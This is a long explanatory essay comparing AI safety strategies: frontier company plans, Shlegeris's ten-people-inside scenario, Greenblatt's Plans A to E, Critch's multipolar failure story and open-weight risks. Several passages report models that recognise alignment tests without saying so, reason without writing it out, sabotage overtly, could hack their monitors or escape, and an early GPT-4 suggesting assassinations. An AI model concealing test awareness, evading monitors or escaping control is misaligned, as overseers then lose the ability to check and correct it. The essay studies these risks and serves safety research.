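Both companies wrote plans for themselves. Shah and colleagues chose the research areas they judged most important for "a frontier AI company to invest in". Anthropic's scenarios vary how hard the problem is but always assume the same builder: a company that has a frontier model and wants to know whether it is safe. The pessimistic scenarios are the only ones in which the outcome depends mainly on what others do.

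The methods also require the developer's cooperation. To run the bumpers cycle, someone has to read the training logs, compare versions of the model from different stages of training, retrain it and hold back its release. An outside researcher can invent a better audit, but usually cannot do any of these things. Anthropic's new monitors also require access to a model's internal activity.

Neither company claims that its own care would be enough. Shah and colleagues do not address racing in their plan, but they acknowledge that restraint by some developers may achieve little if an incautious one races ahead. Their plan for preventing misuse assumes that dangerous capabilities appear in centrally developed frontier models. It works only if all frontier developers take the necessary precautions, because an attacker can switch to the least protected system. Anthropic says that how thoroughly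 it should investigate a warning sign depends partly on whether other developers are already taking much greater risks, which implies that a careful developer with reckless rivals would investigate less.

A company that expects to be the builder can set the chance of use, in the product introduced earlier, close to 1. If only that company will use a method it invents, someone who thinks four companies are equally likely to be the builder should value the method about a quarter as much as the company does. Sharing methods narrows this gap, and both companies favour it. Anthropic wants developers to publish what they learn from each warning sign, and Shah and colleagues hope for a broad consensus on standards.

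### What an outsider adds

The case for empirical work gets weaker for some researchers if the assumptions behind it are true. Buck Shlegeris made this point in 2022 in terms of takeoff speed, roughly how abruptly AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful.

If advanced AI arrives suddenly, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022. People who already worry about catastrophe then do most of the alignment research, and they can work like any other research field by picking the central technical problem and trying to solve it. If advanced AI arrives gradually, many of the same problems appear first in weaker systems, and companies put many people to work on them for commercial reasons. Someone motivated by catastrophic risk should then look for the problems that those people will miss or start on too late, so choosing a project depends partly on predicting which problems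 will be obvious, to whom, and when.

Gradual progress also makes experiments on today's models informative about later ones. Believing in gradual progress therefore raises the value of empirical work as a whole but lowers what one more person adds to it. If a field's output grows with the logarithm of its size, an extra researcher adds 25 times as much to a field of 20 people as to a field of 500. Those sizes roughly match the earlier estimates for original attempts at MIRI's problem and for work on adjusting models' outputs. A factor of 25 could outweigh a large difference in the value of the two programmes.

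But it does not automatically favour theory. Some experiments are neglected too, and a company that would ignore an outsider's theoretical work might still hire that person. Shlegeris himself went on working with language models at Redwood Research, and much of that work was on AI control, meaning safeguards intended to work even if the model is misaligned.

### The objection that too much has to go right

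*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* calls Google's plan the best any frontier company had published, as far as its author knew, but still finds it fragile. Several of the eight conditions it lists are about timing and measurement. Capabilities must improve at a fairly predictable pace, with enough time to find remedies after new ones appear. Someone must be able to tell what level of capability is dangerous, and tests must reveal a model's dangerous capabilities.

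The other conditions are about using AI to align AI. Developers must be able to align the AI that helps them, spot its misalignment easily, or manage without aligning it. That AI must be useful enough to solve alignment without posing an existential threat itself. An AI short of superintelligence must be able to solve the problem. And Google must devote enough of its computing power to alignment, even though it could use that power more profitably.

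This last condition is about the builder's character, and Rohin Shah, the head of Google DeepMind's safety team, also sees the main difficulty as lying with the builder. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. He thought that working out what safety research to do was easier than putting it into practice within a frontier company's competing constraints.

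The essay gives no probabilities for these conditions and argues only that all of them together are much less likely to hold than any one alone. The earlier figure of 43% came from giving each condition an invented 90% chance and treating them as independent. If each has a 90% chance but they are not independent, the chance that all eight hold could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It would probably be above 43%, because several conditions tend to hold or fail together. For instance, gradual progress makes it more likely that there will be time for remedies. But nobody has good estimates for the individual conditions.

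The essay acknowledges that the plan has some breadth, because it includes measures for limiting the damage if alignment fails. The plan is less useful if progress is discontinuous. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Google could mostly plan for continuity, but he also wanted a rough plan for a huge jump. If an experiment at DeepMind produced one, staff would need to know who had the authority to raise the alarm and what would happen next. They would be under heavy pressure not to raise it, so Mowshowitz wanted the company to make strong commitments in advance.

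Anthropic relies more heavily on redundancy. It expects no single safeguard to be reliable, but thinks about half a dozen good ones would together catch any plausible early system that is dangerously misaligned. If each of six independent checks misses a given misaligned model 30% of the time, all six miss it only 0.07% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that something defeats all of them at once, the chance that all six miss it rises to just over 5%, and adding more checks of the same kind barely reduces it.

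### Tests that models recognise

If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, many checks could fail at once, because their results would reveal little about what it does otherwise. UK AISI, the British government's AI security body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model could notice a test and still behave as it always does, but the possibility that it doesn't makes good results weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

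Monitoring models in real use is the natural backup, but it is becoming harder too. Developers often use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring work and found many of them weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to Lindsey, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

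This weakens one step in the argument for bumpers. In 2025, Anthropic thought a deceptive model would struggle to evade every check. One reason was that, if trends in model design continued, such a model could do little more internal reasoning than models at the time. Less than two years later, Anthropic's own model could do much more internal reasoning.

The companies' best answer is to look inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone, which works well only if the description is informative. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which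 the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

In January 2026 Anthropic added more realistic scenarios to Petri, its automated auditing tool, and reported that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that hides its intentions would be a harder test, and is closer to the kind of case the bumpers are meant for.

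In the interview with Wiblin, Shah argued that researchers can already work on the underlying problems, such as how to oversee systems more capable than people, and that they will foresee most difficulties. But he accepted that some risk remains when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over. Even perfect tests of current models would not remove that risk, because a weaker model's good behaviour may not carry over to a model with that power, and developers cannot safely test a model that really has it.

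## The case for cheap methods that a hurried developer will use

Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote their plans for a developer that wants to know whether its model is safe and will hold it back if it isn't. Buck Shlegeris worries that too much safety planning assumes a responsible builder with a substantial lead. In his January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*, he argued for more research aimed at a company that is in a hurry and doesn't take misalignment very seriously.

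Shlegeris sorted developers' situations into four regimes. In the "safety case" regime, a developer must be able to argue convincingly that its system is safe enough to use. His rough standard is that its AI systems have a below 1% chance of escaping in their first year of deployment, and below 5% if they try fairly hard to defeat its safeguards. If every developer met such a standard, AI would pose little danger overall, but he thinks competition will probably make that infeasible. A "rushed reasonable developer" takes the danger seriously but has too little time to be careful. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is also bad at safety work and unwilling to put much effort into it. In an "existential war", the developer thinks defeat by its enemy would be as bad as an AI takeover, so it will accept much greater risks than in peacetime.

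### Ten people on the inside

Shlegeris described one version of the unreasonable developer in detail. In this scenario, about ten people at the company are seriously worried about misalignment. The company as a whole sometimes talks about AI risk but pays little attention to misalignment, and perhaps least of all to scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it has a chance to act on them. Like many start-ups, it lets staff build things without asking much permission. The ten have little political capital, so leaving them alone has to be easier for the company than firing them.

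Safety staff at a hurried developer can try the same things as those at a responsible company. They can collect concrete evidence of danger, which might persuade the leadership to do more. They can add safeguards that make an escape or another disaster less likely. Or they can do alignment research, so that the company's model is as trustworthy as possible when the company starts deferring to AI.

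The safeguards have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's computing power. They must also create almost no work for anyone else, because colleagues will get rid of anything that slows them down, so any method that affects other people's work has to be very simple. The team can make its own part as complicated as it likes. Thinking this through made Shlegeris more enthusiastic about methods whose difficult parts a single team can handle.

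Methods like these have a high chance of use and a modest effect in the product introduced earlier. Suppose two methods are both ready in time and both fit the system. The first would remove half the danger, but a careless company has only a 5% chance of adopting it, so the expected reduction in danger is 2.5%. The second would remove only 5% of the danger but has an 80% chance of adoption, so the expected reduction is 4%.

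Shlegeris thinks that if advanced AI arrives soon, at least some of the competitive companies will probably have no more political will than this. One commenter replied that researchers need not aim at the most likely future, because alignment plans differ so much in how useful they could be that the best one to work on may help only in a minority of cases. That is a fair defence of more ambitious research, including theory, unless the method could only help with a builder that won't exist.

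### The dispute over what ten people could do

Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, had argued for the 3% figure. Ten of 1,000 researchers might naively expect to get 1% of the computing power. Greenblatt thought they could get more because other staff would see the value of some of their projects, such as monitoring how the company uses its own models or training a model to give better forecasts and advice.

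Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also started from 1% but went down to about 0.3%. He argued that a safety team isn't among the teams that need the most computing power, and that its work is presumably less useful to the company than what other researchers are doing, since otherwise those researchers would already be doing it. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had once promised its own alignment team, and said OpenAI broke that promise.

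Shah thought a team could do useful safety work with either 3% or 0.3%, so the difference mattered little to him. His main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's work unaffected. AI companies run complicated systems under many constraints, and even a team that changes nothing has to keep asking colleagues for information. He thought one likely exception was monitoring the company's internal use of its models without delaying it. This would make some people's work harder, but probably not by much, and the team could combine it with analysis the company wanted.

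One reply was that Shah was generalising from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly work on models used inside the company. Shah accepted that he might be relying too much on his own experience, but he thought information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people. He would bet that more staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree than disagree.

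Nobody in the discussion had data, and Shah's experience inside a large AI company deserves some weight. His exception is also close to what Shlegeris had in mind, so they mostly disagree about how many other measures are like it. If there are only two or three, the ten people will soon run out of low-effort things to do, and research that adds one more is valuable.

The scenario also depends on who the ten are. Shah thought a well-chosen ten might achieve something, but ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. One commenter agreed that at least some of them would need drive and political skill that are unusual in the field. The company might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Another commenter suggested that AI might automate so much that the leadership could run a secret project with a small trusted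 group, and the ten might never hear of it.

### Research for another company's model

Far more people who worry about catastrophe will work outside a careless company than inside it, and they can help mainly through exportable research. Which research to export, and who should export it, depends on whether the company is ahead of its rivals or level with them.

If the hurried developer is clearly ahead, its model matters most. Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies further behind should perhaps prioritise research that the leader can adopt over reducing the risk from their own models. They may never be able to examine the leader's model, which favours simple, well-documented methods that don't depend on one company's software.

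If several companies are about equally advanced and some of them are careless, each careless one could cause a catastrophe by itself. Shlegeris thinks worried staff at a careless company should then concentrate on stopping their own employer from causing one, and leave research for everyone's benefit to people at other companies, who have similarly capable models. The insiders' most valuable work is then to install and maintain safeguards, which nobody outside the company can do for them.

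The same reasoning affects where safety researchers should work. Shlegeris usually advises them not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He doesn't extend this advice to Anthropic, where he thinks many people would try to put reasonable methods into practice, so one more person adds much less. Working there can still make sense for someone whose research other companies could use.

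A company may not know whether a rival is far ahead, because companies keep some of their models' abilities private. Evidence of danger is also hard to pass on. A careless company might stop its own staff from publishing or even gathering such evidence, and might distrust evidence from elsewhere. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* mentions a more drastic way to export safety research, in which a responsible company in the lead stops improving its models, lets a rival overtake it and hands over its research, though the rival might not manage to use it.

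Companies don't automatically adopt safety methods that others have published. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, gives the example of constitutional classifiers, filters meant to stop people from misusing a model. More than a year after the paper on them appeared, nobody had released a ready-made version, and small teams at different companies might each be rebuilding the same thing. The essay also cites safety ratings of developers by the organisation SaferAI. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, but a company that adopted the best practices already in use across the industry would score 59%. If those scores are roughly right, companies could improve a good deal just by copying one another. Turning a published method into software that other companies can easily install may therefore be more valuable than inventing a slightly better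 method.

### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) extended this way of thinking to the whole range of political will. It describes five plans, despite its title, and Plan D is essentially the situation of the ten people.

| Plan | Political will | Time or resources for safety | Work favoured | Estimated takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety research during a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities | 7% |
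| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort | Between A and D |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead on safety | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, aimed at a fast and possibly makeshift handoff | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside the company, with little support | A small share of computing power | Getting safety research out of AI systems and preparing a handoff that is plausibly safe | 45% |
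| E | Almost none | Almost none | Increasing political will | 75% |

These risks are Greenblatt's judgements, and he has already changed one of them considerably. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that his risk estimate for Plan A had risen to about 19% by the time of AI 2040, a 2026 scenario he co-wrote around that plan. The figure for Plan D is still about 45%.

Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, based on how likely and how dangerous each plan is. A rough calculation shows why Plan A gets less. The AI 2040 team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Even at 20%, and using the higher risk estimate of 19%, Plan A adds only about 4 percentage points to the total risk. Plan D would add as much if it were only about 8% likely, and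 the CeSIA essay describes it as roughly the present situation.

Plan E is more dangerous still, but there is almost no chance that anyone there would use safety research, so the useful work is to create some political will. Plans C and D are also very dangerous, and somebody would use the research, although in Plan D that is a small team rather than the company. This is why Greenblatt stresses the people who work at and lead AI companies.

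The CeSIA essay objects that these plans treat political will as fixed, when people can change it. Greenblatt's figures partly support the objection. With the revised estimate, moving from Plan D to Plan A would lower the risk by 26 percentage points. Research that cut the risk under Plan D by a tenth would lower it by 4.5 points, about the same expected reduction as a 17% chance of moving from Plan D to Plan A. A campaign would have to be very effective to offer that chance, but a one-tenth cut would also take the work of many researchers. The essay acknowledges a conflict of interest, since CeSIA does this kind of advocacy. Smaller improvements, such as persuading a company in Plan D to behave more like one in Plan C, may also be much easier to achieve than an international agreement.

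### Two ways to make a developer safer

The same essay quotes Shlegeris on how his view has changed. Five years earlier, he thought dealing with misalignment would take deep new insights. He now thinks that about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to implement.

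Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) describes a developer that gives up some usefulness to make its AI safer, but can or will give up only so much. Someone who wants more safety can improve the technology, so that the developer gets more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or increase the developer's "safety budget", so that it accepts a larger loss. At the extreme, the developer might not train or deploy a model whose risks it can't reduce.

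Suppose a developer will accept losing up to 4% of its speed, and there are three measures it could take. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | Loss of speed | Reduction in takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring internal use of models | 2% | 6 points |
| Filtering training data | 2% | 4 points |
| Outside audit | 4% | 5 points |

The developer gets the most safety from monitoring and filtering, which together lower the risk by 10 points. If researchers halve the slowdown from an audit, the developer can combine an audit with monitoring and lower the risk by 11 points. If someone instead persuades the developer to give up 8% of its speed, it can do all three and lower the risk by 15 points. Persuasion lowers the risk more in this example, but with other numbers improving the audit would.

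The model fits a rushed reasonable developer well. This company shares its safety advisers' values and beliefs, and deploys risky systems only when it thinks holding back would be worse, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. It already makes the sacrifices its advisers would choose, so pressing it to make more would be a mistake. Better methods and better evidence about which risks are real both help it. Shlegeris points out the awkward implication that capability research can help it too, because a company that makes faster progress can spend more on safety. He expects this effect to be weaker in practice, since advances soon spread to rivals.

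It also fits some companies with limited political will. Employees who could threaten to quit might win concessions, up to some limit on the total burden to the company. If they choose the concessions themselves, they will pick the ones that reduce risk most within that limit. They can also see from the inside whether the company keeps its promises.

However, reducing the sacrifice that safety requires does not guarantee a safer system, because a developer may settle for the same level of safety and sacrifice less. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance* begins with a possibility of this kind, in which every company learns how to align many AI systems with fairly little sacrifice, yet the systems they deploy are as risky as before.

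### When outsiders apply the pressure

The model fails when a company adopts safeguards to satisfy people whose beliefs differ from those of its safety researchers. If its employees are angry about something they have not thought through, the company will look for the easiest way to calm them. If it hires outside assessors, they have to focus on what they can justify to their audience. If a government requires particular measures, it has to choose them in advance, partly by how easily inspectors can check them, and companies will lobby to change them.

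In the invented example, a regulator might insist on the audit because it is the easiest measure to verify. The company would then use its whole 4% on the audit and lower the risk by 5 points, when the same sacrifice could have lowered it by 10. Asking the company to "do more for safety" might lead it to do more of the less effective work.

A limit on the risk itself would avoid this problem, because a company could meet it in whatever way was cheapest. Shlegeris thinks such a rule is unlikely to work. He expects companies to impose something like a 10 or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, a level regulators would find insane if they believed his estimate. A government that agreed with him would do something much more drastic than set a limit. If a company claims to be below some legal threshold, he expects to conclude that its risk assessment is wrong.

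The White House accord on AI is a current example of outside pressure. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models by the end of December, and hire an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for missing the date. Shlegeris wrote in 2025 that ten worried people at a company are much better than none, and wanted every major developer to have at least a few. A government can easily check that a team exists, but will find it harder to tell whether its members are worried about misalignment or can change anything.

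When outsiders are pressuring a company, Shlegeris recommends judging a proposal by its political feasibility as well as by how much it would burden the company. Feasibility also depends on whether people can understand the proposal, which groups like it and whether anyone can verify that the company has complied. He also recommends that researchers prefer methods that still work when a company applies them without much sincerity. He has favoured AI control partly for this reason, since outsiders can test safeguards against a misaligned model more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned.

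Cheap methods may also have limits. In the 2026 interview, Kokotajlo said it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed, just as nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on seat belts and airbags. A commenter on Shlegeris's 2026 essay worried that as AI systems get better at hacking, they could undo many of the gains from cheap safeguards by attacking the software that monitors them. Cheap methods could still help with earlier and weaker systems, where they might prevent an escape or produce evidence that persuades a company to do more.

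Shlegeris is less confident in the ten-people plan than he was in January 2025. He still thinks it reasonably likely that a few people using cheap methods will be an important source of safety, but he is now more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He worries that years of looking at the problem from a company's point of view have led him to think too much about what people with little influence can do.

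## The case for planning around many developers

Buck Shlegeris looks for safety methods that a hurried company will accept. Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, sees a drawback in methods that companies are eager to have, because companies will fund that research anyway and use the results to release powerful systems sooner. Critch also expects many companies and states to deploy advanced AI, and he thinks the hardest dangers to remove will come from how their systems interact. Those dangers would remain even if every system obeyed its owner.

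### Ten research areas, ranked by likely use

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored ten established fields by how much new work in each would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores entirely subjective. In setting them, he considered everyone likely to use the results, including people with no interest in preventing extinction.

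| Research area | Score out of 10 | Critch's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 1 | Companies need it to launch products, so progress mostly brings launches forward |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | Companies will mostly use it to sell products and advertising |
| Training many AI agents together | 2 | It helps companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might learn to cooperate without humans |
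| Agent foundations | 3 | It is basic to safety, but people could also use it to manipulate the public or build a misaligned system |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | Researchers mostly study one system's accidents, and the harder cases involve several systems |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | It makes AI researchers think about real people, though some of the work helps robots deceive them |
| Fairness | 6 | It gets researchers to encode values that serve a whole society, and works against concentrated power |
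| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | Society will need rules for algorithms that act too fast for people to supervise |
| Interpretability | 8 | Developers misjudge their systems less, and rival institutions can check each other's |
| Accountability | 8 | It could lead to public oversight of what companies develop in private |

Critch mostly gave low scores to work that helps a company sell something and high scores to work that helps other people hold the company to a standard. He put alignment research as a whole in the first group because he thought it would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave governments less time to agree on treaties.

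He thought computer scientists could do the most good by preparing for what the public will later demand of AI companies. If the necessary techniques are ten years away, companies can say a demand is impossible to meet. Once someone has published a working method, that excuse is much harder to make. His model for accountability was the pharmaceutical industry, where companies need permission to develop dangerous viruses and must accept outside audits even if they never plan to release the viruses.

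Critch also doubts that fairly good alignment is enough when AI systems make many decisions. Suppose people delegate a million decisions to an AI system, and any one of them could lead to catastrophe. To be even 55% sure that none does, people must be about 99.99994% sure that each decision is safe. This calculation assumes the decisions are independent, and the chance of no failure is higher if copies of one model make them all.

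One of his forecasts has held up well. He predicted that preference learning would not be at all neglected by 2030 (0 out of 10), and by 2025 adjusting models' outputs through training was already a crowded, industry-funded field.

### Safer launches or earlier ones

Paul Christiano questioned the low score for robustness. Critch assumed that a company releases a system once it is reliable enough, so research changes when the company releases the system but not the system's quality. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

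For example, suppose reliability and speed both start at zero and improve by one point a year. If the company releases its system when reliability reaches 5, it waits five years. Doubling the pace of reliability research cuts the wait to two and a half years, but the released system is no more reliable. If the company instead releases the system when the two scores add up to 10, it also waits five years. Doubling the pace of reliability research then cuts the wait to three years and four months and raises reliability at release from 5 to about 6.7.

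Research speeds up the launch in both cases but makes the system safer only in the second. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he could treat it as roughly the only factor. The two never settled the point, partly because companies keep their release standards confidential.

### The production web

Critch's ranking did not include an example of how the combined effects of many obedient systems could cause a catastrophe. He gave several examples the following year in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powers, rather than one, have advanced AI.

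In the main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing companies turn it into management software, and managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

The most automated firms then trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster than anyone else. Mining, construction, energy and robotic manufacturing companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years they replace nearly all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap. The firms also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the records they need to understand what is happening. Courts cannot help much either, because they judge competition cases by harm to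 consumers, and consumers are doing well.

Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms and cannot shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans can no longer survive.

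Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. Both versions ended the same way as the original because competition drives the process no matter who carries out each step, so aligning or shutting down one company would not stop it. Critch wanted researchers to work on ways to reduce competitive pressure and help institutions cooperate, as well as on the goals of individual systems.

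### Would obedient systems let this happen?

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that the systems in the story are simply misaligned with their owners. Christiano agreed, arguing that a firm run by aligned AI would also automate and trade at full speed but would still give its shareholders the proceeds. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

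Critch answered that the board would have told it not to. Regular meetings to check that the AI is doing what the board wants would slow the company down, so each board gives them up to keep pace with the others, while wishing everyone would stop. Christiano replied that a system that takes its owners' resources and knowingly contributes to their deaths is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. He also pointed out that the companies in the story are trying and failing to make their systems do what they want, which is a reason for more alignment research.

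They also disagreed about how much a firm gains by ignoring human needs. Christiano imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%. He estimated that this person's share of wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is nearer a third. Either way, people could afford to keep themselves alive for a very long time. Critch thought the pressure would be stronger, because groups that care only about production would cooperate across borders. Christiano asked for a concrete case and wasn't satisfied with the answers. He argued, for example, that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals for free would lose out to one that sold them.

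Another commenter argued that governments would step in, because honest AI advisers would warn leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including them. The governments with the power to force a slowdown are also few enough to strike a bargain, the commenter argued. Critch still put the chance of extinction through a race to the bottom at 10% or more this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. A further reply gave a hypothetical example of two countries whose well-meaning AI systems are bad at military strategy and persuade their leaders to adopt automatic retaliation. The critics thought that any AI powerful enough to get such a role should be able to forecast the resulting war.

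Critch's critics have the better case against the story as he told it, because it requires either systems that hide a disaster from their owners or owners who ignore repeated warnings. But their case depends on alignment good enough to produce honest warnings and on a small number of powers able to act on them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* similarly concludes that humanity could probably survive superintelligent systems under human control if only a handful of governments had them.

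Having several systems might even be safer than having one. *The polarity problem* gives an example in which each superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If only one is built, humanity has about a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many are built, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and that may be enough to protect humanity. This argument holds only if each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others. If every developer copies the same alignment method, either nearly all of the systems or nearly none of them may be aligned.

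### Who will use the research

In 2024 Critch argued more broadly that no kind of technical safety research is sure to help. An obedient AI can help its user build an unsafe one. Interpretability tools help developers understand their models, which lets them build the next ones faster. A truthful AI will also give truthful answers to someone designing a dangerous system. Companies almost immediately adopt any method that makes AI do what people want, both in their products and in their own programming tools.

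He advised working out who will receive an idea and what they will do with it, and admitted that he had no simple rule for this. He didn't conclude that researchers should stop, or that faster progress is always bad. He was glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to terms with what AI could do.

One reader replied that obedience is still worth working on if the main danger is AI that nobody controls. On that view, the work helps on average, even if it also speeds up AI progress, and researchers don't need to predict each use. Another reader doubted that anyone has good models of how societies use technology, even in hindsight. This is a problem for Critch, because a researcher with a bad model of society may choose research topics no better than one with no model. But some uses are easy to predict. For example, a company will use a method that improves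 its product.

### Four ways that alignment work can backfire

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) addressed the same worry from the perspective of governments and charitable foundations that fund alignment research. It advised them to favour work that reduces large-scale risks over work that mainly makes AI more useful, which companies will fund themselves. It also described four ways alignment work could increase danger.

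Alignment work might advance AI capabilities more than safeguards. Funders can ask outside experts to check for this in advance, and researchers can share sensitive findings only with groups working to reduce risk. It might also create a false sense of security. The remedies for this are independent audits, clear statements about whether a method will still work on more capable systems, and the means to change or withdraw a system after release.

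The third problem is a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system earns its developer 10 and benefits society by 20, but that in an accident the developer would lose 100 and society 1,000. The developer will release the system if the chance of an accident is below 10%, but society gains only if the chance is below 2%. Research that lowers the chance from 15% to 5% therefore leaves society worse off, because the developer now releases the system. Guest and colleagues suggested that regulators require licenses for risky releases, and that developers protect their models from theft so that fewer people can decide alone to release them.

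The fourth is a "bad principal", where the AI obeys someone who wants to do harm. To address this, they proposed denying malicious groups access to large computing clusters, limiting the open release of the most powerful models, punishing misuse and strengthening society's defences. They still thought alignment work was extremely valuable, and expected these measures to make it clearly beneficial overall.

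### When anyone can download the model

Several of those remedies fail once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and train it further. The developer cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. The bargain among a handful of governments also becomes harder. The commenter who proposed that bargain said the situation could change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. In one version of Critch's story, the process begins when a company releases free software for automated bargaining.

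OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. According to a tester quoted by Guest and colleagues, it responded to someone posing as an anti-AI radical by suggesting that they assassinate leading figures in AI, whom it named. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but people who strip the refusals from a downloaded model may get something similar.

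Safeguards for these models have to survive deliberate attempts to remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removing text related to biological weapons from the training data to keep a model from learning it. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had mostly failed within a few dozen steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, and the filtering did no visible harm to their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering also helps much more against misuse than against misalignment, because it limits what a model knows but doesn't change its aims.

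Ordinary businesses already use downloadable models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a November 20 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, capable and easy to customise. They called this a security risk, warned that replacing the models later would take years, and wanted to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

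When one company trains a model and another, often in a different country, decides how to use it, any safety method that only the original developer can apply has to be in place before release. Later safeguards, such as monitoring, depend on thousands of firms that may employ no safety researchers, so they have to come as software those firms can install without much expertise.

A single company might still build the first advanced AI and keep the weights private. But if others can download a comparable system a year later, that company's caution protects the world for only a year, unless it or a government uses the time to prepare for everyone else's systems.

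## How careful the leading developers have been

A developer's behavior so far is the best available guide to how it would build the first advanced AI. Most promises require no sacrifice when a company makes them, so the more informative cases are those where a company had to give something up to keep a promise, or made a sacrifice it hadn't promised.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superhuman AI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the problem in those four years. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the team, that the team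 never got close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power grows tenfold in four years, a fifth of the original amount is only 2% of the final total. That share is within the range Ryan Greenblatt and Rohin Shah considered for ten worried employees at a careless company.

### Written policies and the people who grade them

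The leading developers publish frameworks that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision mostly added commitments, including safety reviews before some large internal uses of advanced models.

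Anthropic weakened its commitments the most. Its 2023 policy promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Time reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise, and Anthropic's chief scientist told the magazine that stopping alone would not help while competitors raced ahead. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed the company to publishing regular risk reports.

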